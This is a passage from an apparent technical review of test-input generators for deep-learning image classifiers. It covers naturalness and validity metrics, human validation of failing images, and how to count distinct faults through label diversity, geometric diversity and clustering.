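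Some of the study's other explanations also fit its results poorly. Mzoughi and colleagues attribute DeepHunter's weak results on complex datasets to its small changes, yet on ImageNet its average change was more than twice DeepFault's and nearly ten times AdvGAN's. They also describe DeepFault as consistent, although its success rate was 1% on one dataset and 90% on another.

A generator's speed is misleading without its error rate. On MNIST, DeepFault took 0.178 seconds per image and AdvGAN took 15.6, making DeepFault about 88 times as fast per image. But DeepFault needed about 100 images to find one error. Dividing the time per image by the error rate gives 17.8 seconds per failing image for DeepFault and 15.7 for AdvGAN.

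The study cannot show why the rankings change between datasets, because the network also changed and Mzoughi had to modify the tools for ImageNet. It also does not isolate the effect of white-box access, because the two white-box tools are the only ones that edit pixels without a generative model.

### LPIPS as a measure of naturalness

Mzoughi and colleagues measured naturalness with LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, designed it to estimate how different two images look to people. It runs both images through an image-recognition network, which was AlexNet in this study. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations. LPIPS rescales each list to a length of 1 and compares the lists for the two images:

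*d* = Σ_layers (1 / number of positions) × Σ_positions ‖*w* ⊙ (*y* − *y*₀)‖²

Here *y* and *y*₀ are the rescaled lists for the generated image and its seed, and ⊙ multiplies each difference by a learned weight from *w*. If the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the generated image and (4, 3) for the seed, the rescaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08, before averaging.

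Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, mostly about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. AlexNet's activations matched 68.9% of these choices before any weights were adjusted, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance. People agreed with one another only 73.9% of the time, so LPIPS, which compares such activations, is a reasonable measure of similarity.

How natural an image looks is different from how similar it is to its seed. A 4 redrawn in someone else's handwriting could look entirely natural yet be far from its seed, while faint artificial speckles could leave a 4 close to its seed. Zhang and colleagues describe their dataset as focused on "perceptual similarity, rather than quality assessment". They also used patches of only 64 by 64 pixels so that people would judge low-level appearance rather than content. LPIPS may therefore measure only a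 small distance when a short stroke turns a 4 into a 9. MNIST digits are also very different from the photographs that people judged.

Newer measures address some of these problems. *CLPIPS* (2026) points out that LPIPS puts differences in colour, composition and content on one scale. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) describes two alternatives: DISTS, which assesses structure and texture separately, and PieAPP, which learns from people's choices between distorted images. But both still compare an image with a reference. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured naturalness more directly by collecting human ratings of attacks on self-driving systems and training a network to predict them.

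Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools with higher success and error rates tended to produce less natural images. This pattern is strongest on ImageNet, where it depends partly on SINVAD's invalid images. On MNIST, however, AdvGAN had both the highest success rate and the lowest LPIPS distance.

### Variation in size as a measure of diversity

The study measures diversity by the standard deviation of the size of the changes, which does not capture what changed. Suppose one tool brightens every 4 by a different amount and always makes the classifier output 9. Another tool slants one digit, breaks the stroke of a second and adds a loop to a third, changing each by the same total amount and causing three different wrong labels. The first tool has the higher standard deviation, although the second has found a wider variety of errors.

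Tools that make larger changes also tend to have larger standard deviations. SINVAD has the highest standard deviation on MNIST, at 1.45, but this is 15% of its average change. DeepHunter's standard deviation is 0.64, which is 26% of its average, so dividing by the average reverses their order. The same happens on CIFAR-10, where the figures are 17% for SINVAD and 40% for DeepHunter.

The units are also unclear. The study's formula averages the change over all pixels, but on a 0-to-1 scale this average could not exceed 1 for a grey digit, so the reported figures must use another scale or measure the distance across the whole image. They are therefore safer for comparing tools within a dataset than between datasets. Counting the different wrong labels from each seed would be a better simple measure of diversity, though grouping errors into distinct faults takes more work.

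### Which counts to report together

A tester should report the success rate, the error rate and the number of images per seed together. The last two give the average number of errors per seed, but the median is also useful because a few fragile seeds can dominate the average. The report should also state whether *G* includes every image the tool tried.

These counts still include images that might not be real errors. *VLTest* (2026), which tests models that combine images with text, checks each candidate failure before counting it. Among candidates in which only the image had changed, it confirmed between 86.3% and 91.6%, depending on the task and model. The valid share can be much lower. When Merabishvili and colleagues ran their generator without regularisation, people judged only 11 of 25 failing MNIST images valid. They also reported that the generator needed 42 seeds per valid failure.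 This measure is a useful addition to the other counts because a tool cannot improve its score by producing invalid images.

SINVAD's perfect score on ImageNet included black images. Mzoughi reports that the tool's generative model could not be adapted to images of that size. A classifier has to give a black image some label. If a tool turned every seed into the same black image, that label would be wrong for every seed outside one class. With seeds spread evenly over the classes, the tool would have a success rate of 99.9% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 90% on MNIST's ten, without any searching.

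SINVAD's other measures on ImageNet were also warning signs. Its LPIPS distance was by far the highest in the study, and its average change was infinite, even though a black image differs from a photograph by a finite amount. Anyone who looked at a few of the images would have seen the problem immediately, so testers should look at some before ranking any tool that scores close to 100%.

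## Checking that a failing image is valid and keeps its label

A changed label reveals a fault in the classifier only if people can recognise the new image and disagree with the label the classifier gives it. SINVAD's black ImageNet images clearly do not meet this condition, but most cases need closer inspection.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the classifier's domain. For a classifier of animals, a sharp photograph of a car is invalid, but a crudely edited photograph of a dog is valid as long as people can still see an animal. Label preservation is stricter because people must give the image the same label as its seed. Neither property requires the image to resemble its seed or to be realistic, that is, to look like a natural image from the domain.

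These four images, all generated from a clear handwritten 4, have different combinations of the properties:

| Generated image | Valid | Keeps its label | Realistic | Similar to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 with grey speckles on the black background | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same 4 with its upper arms joined, making a clear 9 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 4 in someone else's handwriting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
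| A tangle of pen strokes | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the classifier outputs 9 for all four images. It is wrong about the speckled 4 and the 4 in different handwriting, and the tangle has no correct label. It is right about the second image, because the generator has turned the digit into a 9. The generator's label for that image is still 4, so a developer who added it to the training data with that label would be training the classifier on an error.

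An image can also lose its seed's label and still expose an error. If people see a 9 and the classifier outputs 7, the classifier is wrong, though the tool recorded a different error. The safest test is whether the prediction differs from the label people give the image, regardless of the seed's label.

In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give a partial argument that small pixel changes preserve labels. They rely on the observation that images with different labels in real collections are at least some distance 2*r* apart. If a tool moves a seed by less than *r*, the result is still more than *r* from every image of another class, so it is closer to the seed than to any of them. However, testers have to estimate *r* from the images they have, and closeness in pixels does not guarantee that people can recognise the result.

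### What MSE, SSIM and FID measure

Researchers often use automatic measures in place of human judgement. The simplest is mean squared error, or MSE, which averages the squared differences between the *n* pixel values of two images:

MSE = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and structure. Leaving out the small constants that prevent division by zero, it is:

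SSIM = [2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)] × [2σσ′ / (σ² + σ′²)] × [cov(*x*, *x*′) / (σσ′)]

Here μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two images, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of their pixel values, and the covariance measures whether the same places are bright in both. Identical images score 1.

Suppose a grey patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an MSE of 0.01 and an SSIM of 0.98. Randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by 0.1 gives the same MSE, but the SSIM falls to about 0.89 because the noise disturbs the pattern.

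Like LPIPS, both measure similarity to the seed rather than realism or validity. For ARGUS on LeNet-4, Duan and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.987 when the other image's share was 0.1 and 0.864 when it was 0.3. The larger share made images less similar to their seeds, but SSIM does not measure whether people would still give them the same label.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes closer to measuring realism. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to evaluate generative models. It compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of those features:

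FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With only one feature, the FID is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 4 + 1, or 5. A lower score means the two sets are more alike.

FID gives one number for the whole set, so it cannot identify a bad image. It also ignores labels. If a tool turned every 4 into a perfect 9 and vice versa, the FID could be close to zero even though none of those images had kept its label. Byun and colleagues add that FID is unreliable for comparing datasets, because images from a dataset with a higher FID sometimes looked more real than those from one with a lower FID.

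### How DAIV and SelfOracle set their thresholds

Automated validators try to judge each image separately. The two best known, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE usually reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an image is outside the domain.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced the method that Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. It works as follows:

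1. The VAE encodes the image, and its decoder predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel.
2. DAIV calculates how probable the original image is under these predictions.
3. The tester runs the same calculation on a set of valid images and a set of invalid ones. The invalid images should be the same size but show different things, such as clothing for a digit classifier.
4. The tester tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two sets.
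5. DAIV rejects any generated image whose probability is below this threshold.

The score for each threshold is the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that are valid) with recall (the share of valid images that DAIV accepts):

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tester has 1,000 digits and 1,000 pictures of clothing. A threshold that accepts 990 digits and 20 pictures of clothing has an F-measure of 0.985. A stricter threshold that accepts 900 digits and no clothing has an F-measure of 0.947, so the tester uses the first threshold.

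Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, presented SelfOracle as a way to warn self-driving cars about unfamiliar conditions. It needs no invalid images. It calculates the MSE between each training image and its reconstruction, then fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, the share of ordinary images that SelfOracle may wrongly reject. The threshold is:

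θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε)

*F* is the cumulative distribution, so a share ε of the area under the fitted curve lies above θ. In one of the paper's examples, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises the threshold to about 0.086. Riccio and Tonella used 0.01%, so their version of SelfOracle rejected only images with reconstruction errors much larger than usual.

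DAIV's threshold depends on the choice of invalid images, while SelfOracle's depends on how many false alarms the tester will tolerate. Neither validator checks whether the image has kept its seed's label.

### The first study of invalid test images

Dola and colleagues were the first to study how many invalid images test generators produce. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four MNIST classifiers and four classifiers for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. DeepConcolic is a white-box tool that combines ordinary runs of a network with symbolic reasoning about its neurons.

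Their VAE rejected 42% of the generated images on average, including all of DeepConcolic's. The rate depended heavily on the type of change. On MNIST, the VAE rejected more than 90% of the images in which DeepXplore covered part of the digit with a patch, but less than 1% of those in which DeepXplore altered small squares.

In 72% of the comparisons, these invalid images achieved at least as much neuron coverage as the valid ones. In one example, 100 valid DeepXplore images covered 69.2% of a small network's neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. A tool designed to increase coverage may therefore score higher by generating invalid images.

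Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective to steer the search towards images the VAE would classify as valid. With 200 seeds per dataset, the modified tool found 191 valid failing images across the four MNIST networks, while the original found 36. On SVHN, the counts were 141 and 85. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check the results, so these numbers do not show that people would consider the images valid.

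Results from a second validator cast doubt on the 42% figure. Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly, and the new validator rejected every DLFuzz image for all four MNIST classifiers. The VAE had rejected less than 1% of the DLFuzz images for one of those classifiers. Both validators had separated real digits from clothing almost perfectly, with F-measures of 0.99, so success at that task is weak evidence of how well a validator judges altered digits.

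### Five generators and 220 people

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the images from their five generators. Each generator produced 100 failing images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5. Each one except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, starting from the pizza class. No generator had a budget limit.

The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two assessors judged each image, and the percentages below exclude images on which they disagreed about validity. Label preservation is the share of valid images that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

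| Tool | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

SINVAD and Feature Perturbations nearly always produced a recognisable MNIST digit, but more than 40% of their valid images no longer showed a 5. The ImageNet percentages are based on at most 20 images per tool. SINVAD's are based on only ten, because people disagreed about the other half.

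### From raw failures to true errors on SVHN

The SVHN results show how much these checks can change a ranking. Every tool starts with 100 failing images, and an image counts as a true error under the seed's label only if it is valid and kept that label. For DeepXplore, 77% of the images were valid and 79% of those kept their label, so 61% were true errors.

| Tool | Valid | Label kept, if valid | True errors | Images agreed on | Confirmed errors |
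|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% | 68 | 41 |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% | 73 | 35 |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% | 75 | 28 |
| SINVAD | 90% | 9% | 8% | 74 | 6 |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% | 76 | 4 |

SINVAD ranks second and DeepXplore fourth on validity alone. After the correction, DeepXplore ranks first, with more than seven times SINVAD's share of true errors. SINVAD generated convincing house numbers, but they were usually no longer 5s. Riccio and Tonella suggest this is because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep the values inside its generative model within the range seen during training.

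The 61% applies only to the images on which people agreed. The last column estimates how many of the original 100 images the assessors confirmed as true errors. For DeepXplore, people agreed on 68 images, and 61% of those is about 41. The total would be 41 if none of the 32 dropped images were true errors and 73 if all of them were. The range for DLFuzz is 35 to 62, which overlaps with DeepXplore's. Even without the dropped images, 41 out of 68 and 35 out of 73 are not significantly different (Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.2). SINVAD's range of 6 to 32 is below both.

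These totals could also miss some errors. If SINVAD turned a 5 into a 1 and the classifier output 7, the classifier was wrong, but the image counts here as one that lost its label. The published percentages don't separate such cases from cases where the classifier correctly output 1.

### Where the automated validators fail

Riccio and Tonella also compared DAIV and SelfOracle with the human judgements. They report a "good match", with an average accuracy of 78%. However, a validator that accepted every image would have done better:

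| Validator | Images on which it agreed with people (out of 914) | Invalid images it rejected (out of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 643 (70%) | 40 |
| SelfOracle | 741 (81%) | 29 |
| Accept everything | 819 (90%) | 0 |

Accuracy is misleading here because people considered most of the images valid. The second column is more useful, but it also makes the validators look better than they are. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were DeepJanus images from SVHN, but SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including all 46 that people accepted. DeepJanus had redrawn the coloured house numbers in black and white, so none of the images resembled the training data.

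The validators did worst on DeepXplore's MNIST images. People accepted 75 of them and rejected 18. DAIV accepted only 10 of the 75 and SelfOracle only 15, yet both accepted all 18 that people rejected. DAIV therefore agreed with people on about 11% of the images, and SelfOracle on about 16%.

Many of the wrongly rejected images had backgrounds that were not completely black. Real MNIST backgrounds are black, so a decoder can learn to predict very little variation in those pixels. Suppose it predicts a brightness of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under a normal distribution, a faint speckle of 0.2 is then about 3,000 times less likely than a black pixel. A few speckles that people easily ignore can therefore give the whole image an extremely low likelihood. A VAE may wrongly accept some invalid images for a similar reason. DeepXplore's lighting changes made some images almost entirely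 black or white, and a VAE trained on MNIST should easily reconstruct a nearly black image.

On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that both assessors rejected as showing no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella explain that the VAE had learned so many textures and edges from ImageNet's varied photographs that it could reconstruct almost anything, even an incoherent mix of familiar parts.

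Another option is to train a validator on human judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) does this through active learning, in which the program chooses images for people to label next. This could reduce the number of images people need to check, but they would still have to label some.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models under one search

Riccio and Tonella's tools differed in both their search methods and how they made images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* used the same genetic algorithm with three kinds of generative model: VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can start with pure noise and gradually turn it into a picture. The study's diffusion model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned for each task.

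For each combination of model and task, the experiment started with 100 images and used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. The search then had up to 250 rounds to make the classifier change its label. The human evaluation involved 364 people, with two assessing each image. The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of failing images, the number of those that were valid, and the number of valid images that also kept their label.

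| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model produced the most failing images but the fewest that passed both checks. On CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks, it produced the most true errors. The paper states that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the figures are 37 for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, which is a difference of 32 and a ratio of about seven.

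The paper finds no clear evidence across all the models that larger steps harm validity or label preservation. For the diffusion model on SVHN, however, the larger step raised the number of failing images from 66 to 95 but reduced the number that were valid and kept their label from 15 to 4.

The validity percentages in this study are not directly comparable with Riccio and Tonella's. Both studies exclude disputed images from the number of valid ones, but only Riccio and Tonella also remove them from the total. For SINVAD on SVHN, 67 valid images are 90% of the 74 on which people agreed but only 67% of the original 100.

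### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

Merabishvili and colleagues tested truncation, a simple way to make a GAN's images more typical. It moves each latent vector *w* towards the average vector *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

With ψ = 1, the vector stays the same, and with ψ = 0.6, it keeps 60% of its distance from the average. For example, if the average is (0, 0), ψ = 0.6 changes (2, −1) to (1.2, −0.6). Smaller values of ψ usually make images more realistic but less varied.

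The study collected 25 failing images for each setting and asked two people whether each image was a valid example of its original class. A "yes" therefore meant that the person judged the image valid and its label unchanged.

| Setting on MNIST | Seeds used | Accepted by people | Diversity (average LPIPS between images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1 (no truncation) | 504 | 11 of 25 (44%) | 0.194 |
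| ψ = 0.8 | 461 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 0.215 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 455 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0.152 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 448 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 0.143 |
| Adaptive | 161 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 0.252 |

The adaptive version lowers ψ only as far as each seed needs to pass an automatic check. It used about 11 seeds per accepted image, compared with 23 at ψ = 0.6 and 46 without truncation. (The paper's text gives 42 for the last figure, but its table implies 46.)

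The increase from 11 to 20 accepted images is good evidence that truncation helped on MNIST, but 25 images are too few to show that 0.6 is better than 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose only from 13 to 17. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, people already accepted 23 without truncation, so there was little room for improvement.

### A protocol for human checking

Testers should sample at random from each tool's failing images, not from everything it generates. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people correctly classified 99.7% of 300 altered ImageNet images, but the sample came from all the generated images. The share that keep their label can be much lower among failures. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 images and 1% of them change class. If the classifier gives all 100 of these their correct new class, the test wrongly records them as failures. If it also makes 300 real errors on the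 other images, a quarter of the 400 recorded failures are false. This problem grows as classifiers improve, because they make fewer real errors. Riccio and Tonella found in an earlier study that failing images were more likely to be invalid when the classifier was good.

A sample of 100 images per tool gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points when half are true errors. Taking at most one image per seed prevents a few seeds from dominating the sample.

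The survey should ask "Which digit does this image show?" and offer all ten digits, "none of these" and "unsure". Asking "Is this still a 4?" encourages people to see a 4. The survey should also hide the seed image, the predicted label and the name of the tool, and show images from all the tools in random order.

A list of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be impractical, so the 2025 benchmark offered the expected class, the eight classes that the classifier predicted most often, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Measuring realism as well requires a separate question, because a speckled 4 can be clear and still look artificial. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) collected separate ratings for label preservation and realism and treated "unsure" as a sign of ambiguity.

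**Checking attention.** Riccio and Tonella put one image with an obvious answer in each survey and rejected responses from anyone who got it wrong. They also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. One check is weak when there are few options, since a person guessing among four answers passes 25% of the time. Two checks reduce this to about 6%. Testers should also include some unaltered images from the original dataset, because people may disagree even about these. SVHN photographs, for example, are small and blurred.

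**Choosing the number of raters.** Two people should judge each image independently, with a third deciding when they disagree. Suppose each person is right 90% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether an image is valid, and their mistakes are independent. The first two will both be right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. With the third person, the majority is right 97% of the time, and each image needs only 2.18 judgements on average.

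The tester should also report how far agreement exceeds chance. Fleiss' kappa, which Weissl and colleagues used, measures this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When nearly every image is valid, raters will often agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time but would agree 80% of the time by chance, kappa is only 0.5.

**Handling disagreement.** Merabishvili and colleagues had their two raters discuss disputed images until they agreed. This gives every image an answer, but the more persuasive rater may decide it, so testers should record the independent answers first. If three people give three different labels, or most choose "unsure", the image should count as ambiguous and stay in the total. An image counts as a confirmed error when the majority's label is a class in the domain and differs from the classifier's prediction, even if it also differs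 from the seed's label. The tester can then report the number of confirmed errors, both alone and with the ambiguous images added as an upper bound.

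## Telling distinct faults from repeated ones

Many confirmed errors can come from the same fault. Suppose a classifier misclassifies steeply slanted 4s as 9s. A generator slants a 4 until the predicted label changes, then makes 3,000 tiny variations of that image. Every variation is a valid 4 with the wrong predicted label, but they reveal only one weakness. BET can produce such repeats because its successive errors may differ in only a single slice of pixels.

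In ordinary software, developers can count faulty lines of code instead of failures. If a shop's program gives a discount for "more than 10" items when it should give one for "10 or more", every order of exactly ten items fails. Correcting that one line removes all those failures. A neural network has no single faulty line to count, because its mistakes come from its weights, thousands or millions of which contribute to each prediction. Changing the weights that make it read slanted 4s as 9s would also affect its predictions for other images, so developers usually repair a network by retraining it on more examples.

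### Four meanings of "fault"

Researchers use the word "fault" for several different things, because a classifier has no faulty lines of code to count. Suppose a classifier misclassifies slanted digits because nearly all its training images were upright. A test generator starts from one 4 and one 7 and finds 3,000 slanted 4s that the classifier labels as 9s and 500 slanted 7s that it labels as 1s.

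| What counts as one fault | Faults in this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction | 3,500 | Counts near-copies separately |
| A wrong label reached from a seed | 2 | Merges different problems that lead to the same label |
| A cluster of similar errors | Probably 2 | Depends on how the tester measures similarity |
| A cause that retraining removes | 1 | Expensive to check, and retraining also changes other predictions |

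A cause that retraining removes is closest to what a developer wants to know. The other counts are cheaper substitutes.

### Label diversity and Shannon diversity

Label diversity is the number of different wrong labels the classifier gives to the inputs a generator makes from one seed, usually averaged over all seeds. The BET and ARGUS papers both report it. It is easy to calculate and has no settings to adjust, but it ignores how often each label occurs.

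Shannon diversity takes frequency into account. If *p*ᵢ is the share of errors with wrong label *i*, then:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of labels, which is easier to interpret than *H*. Suppose a tool produces 100 errors from an image of a 4, and 97 of them have the label 9 while the other three have the labels 1, 6 and 7. The label diversity is 4, but *H* is only 0.17 and the effective number is 1.2. If each label occurred 25 times, *H* would be 1.39 and the effective number would be 4.

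### Geometric diversity

Neither measure can distinguish a slanted 4 from a broken 4 if the classifier calls both a 9. Geometric diversity compares the images themselves. Like FID, it uses lists of features from an image-recognition network. The tester puts these lists in a table *V* with one row per image. The score is a determinant:

*G* = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

Each entry in the similarity matrix *V* *V*ᵀ is the dot product of two images' feature vectors. The determinant of the matrix is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. If two images are alike, their vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the shape is almost flat and its volume is small.

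Suppose three failing 4s have the feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each vector has a length of 1, so each image's similarity to itself is 1. The similarities between the three pairs are *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.36. For three vectors of length 1, the determinant is:

*G* = 1 + 2*abc* − *a*² − *b*² − *c*² = 1 + 0 − 0.64 − 0 − 0.13 = 0.23

Replacing the middle image changes the score:

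| Middle image | Geometric diversity of the three |
|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6, 0), as above | 0.23 |
| (0.96, 0.28, 0), a near-copy of the first | 0.05 |
| (1, 0, 0), an exact copy of the first | 0 |

Three images with no features in common would score 1.

A single duplicate reduces the score of any set to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The score is also zero if there are more images than features. Scores for sets of different sizes are not comparable. For example, if the feature vectors have unit length, adding an image can never raise the score, however unusual it is. A tester comparing two tools should therefore draw the same number of failing images from each.

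In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether geometric diversity rises when a set of images becomes more varied. They began with 20 sets of 100 images, each set from a single class, and replaced some images with ones from a growing number of other classes. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation of the features mostly rose, but less steadily. A third measure, based on how much a file-compression program can shrink the whole set, barely changed and took about an hour per set.

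### Fault clustering step by step

Geometric diversity gives a score for a whole set, not a number of faults. To estimate that number, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar errors and counted the groups:

1. **Collect the errors.** They ran each classifier on its training and test images and kept the ones it got wrong.
2. **Extract features.** VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, gave 512 features per image. They added the true label and the predicted label, for a total of 514.
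3. **Reduce the dimensions.** With so many features, even similar images can be far apart, which makes groups hard to find. A program called UMAP replaces the features with a shorter list of numbers while trying to keep neighbouring images close together.
4. **Cluster by density.** A program called HDBSCAN looks for regions where many images lie close together and makes each one a cluster. Clusters can have any shape, and the tester does not have to choose their number in advance. Images in sparse regions count as noise and belong to no cluster.
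5. **Validate the clusters.** One check is the Silhouette score. If *a* is an image's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). For *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, it is 0.75. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each classifier, scored them with this measure and a similar one designed for density-based clusters, and also looked at the features within clusters.

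| Classifier | Errors (training and test) | Clusters | Errors per cluster | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 9,270 | 85 | 109 | 0.64 |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 11,296 | 137 | 82 | 0.71 |
| LeNet-4 (Fashion MNIST) | 6,793 | 141 | 48 | 0.65 |
| 12-layer network (CIFAR-10) | 2,880 | 187 | 15 | 0.71 |
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 3,575 | 177 | 20 | 0.75 |
| LeNet-5 (SVHN) | 3,160 | 147 | 21 | 0.69 |

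LeNet-1 made almost four times as many errors as the 12-layer network, but its errors formed fewer clusters. Between 3% and 9% of each classifier's test errors were noise.

A high Silhouette score shows that the clusters are well separated, but not that each has its own cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for separate causes in the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. For each of a classifier's ten largest clusters, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the original training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times per cluster. ResNet20 then classified 69% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 30% of the images in other clusters. For the 12-layer network, the paper reports averages of 67% and 28%, although the ten individual results for held-out images average 65%.

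These differences are good evidence that images in a cluster have something in common, but they do not prove that each cluster has a separate cause. If most of a cluster's images are cats, training on them may make the network more likely to output "cat", which would correct many of the held-out images too. Comparing two clusters with the same true and predicted labels would test this. After retraining on any one cluster, the 12-layer network classified between 27% and 29% of the images in the other clusters correctly. Some of this improvement may come from retraining itself, since a retrained network makes somewhat different errors. The published results include no network retrained on the original data alone, which would have measured this effect.

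### 1,000 errors in 4 clusters against 100 errors in 12

To compare two generators, the tester should cluster their confirmed errors together, because separate runs could draw the boundaries between clusters differently. Suppose two invented tools, X and Y, have the same budget of 10,000 passes through the network:

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clusters | 4 | 12 |
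| Errors in each cluster | 900, 60, 30 and 10 | 10 in two clusters, 8 in the other ten |
| Effective number of clusters | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| Clusters that the other tool missed | 2 | 10 |
| Passes per cluster | 2,500 | 833 |

Tool X finds ten times as many errors as Tool Y but only a third as many clusters, and 90% of its errors are in one cluster. A random sample of 100 of Tool X's errors would contain about 3.6 clusters on average, so most of the errors it found after the first 100 were repeats.

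Tool Y is the better choice for finding different weaknesses. Tool X still found two clusters that Tool Y missed, so using both tools would reveal 14 clusters. Tool X could also be more useful to a developer who wants many examples of one weakness for retraining. The size of a cluster does not measure how common the problem is in normal use, because it depends on which images the generator produced.

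### Do diversity and coverage track fault clusters?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used their clusters to compare white-box coverage measures with black-box diversity measures. For each of the six classifiers, they drew 60 random samples of test images at each of five sizes: 100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000. They scored each sample on every measure and counted the fault clusters that its errors fell into. They then calculated Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two measures put the samples in the same order and about 0% if the orders are unrelated.

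This gave 30 correlations per measure. The coverage measures included the original neuron coverage, several finer-grained versions of it and two kinds of surprise coverage. Surprise coverage depends on how unusual an image's activations are compared with those of the training images.

| Measure | Access to the classifier | Significant positive correlations (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | None | 30 |
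| Standard deviation of features | None | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | White-box | 5 |
| Top-*k* coverage | White-box | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | White-box | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | White-box | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | White-box | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | White-box | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | White-box | 0 |

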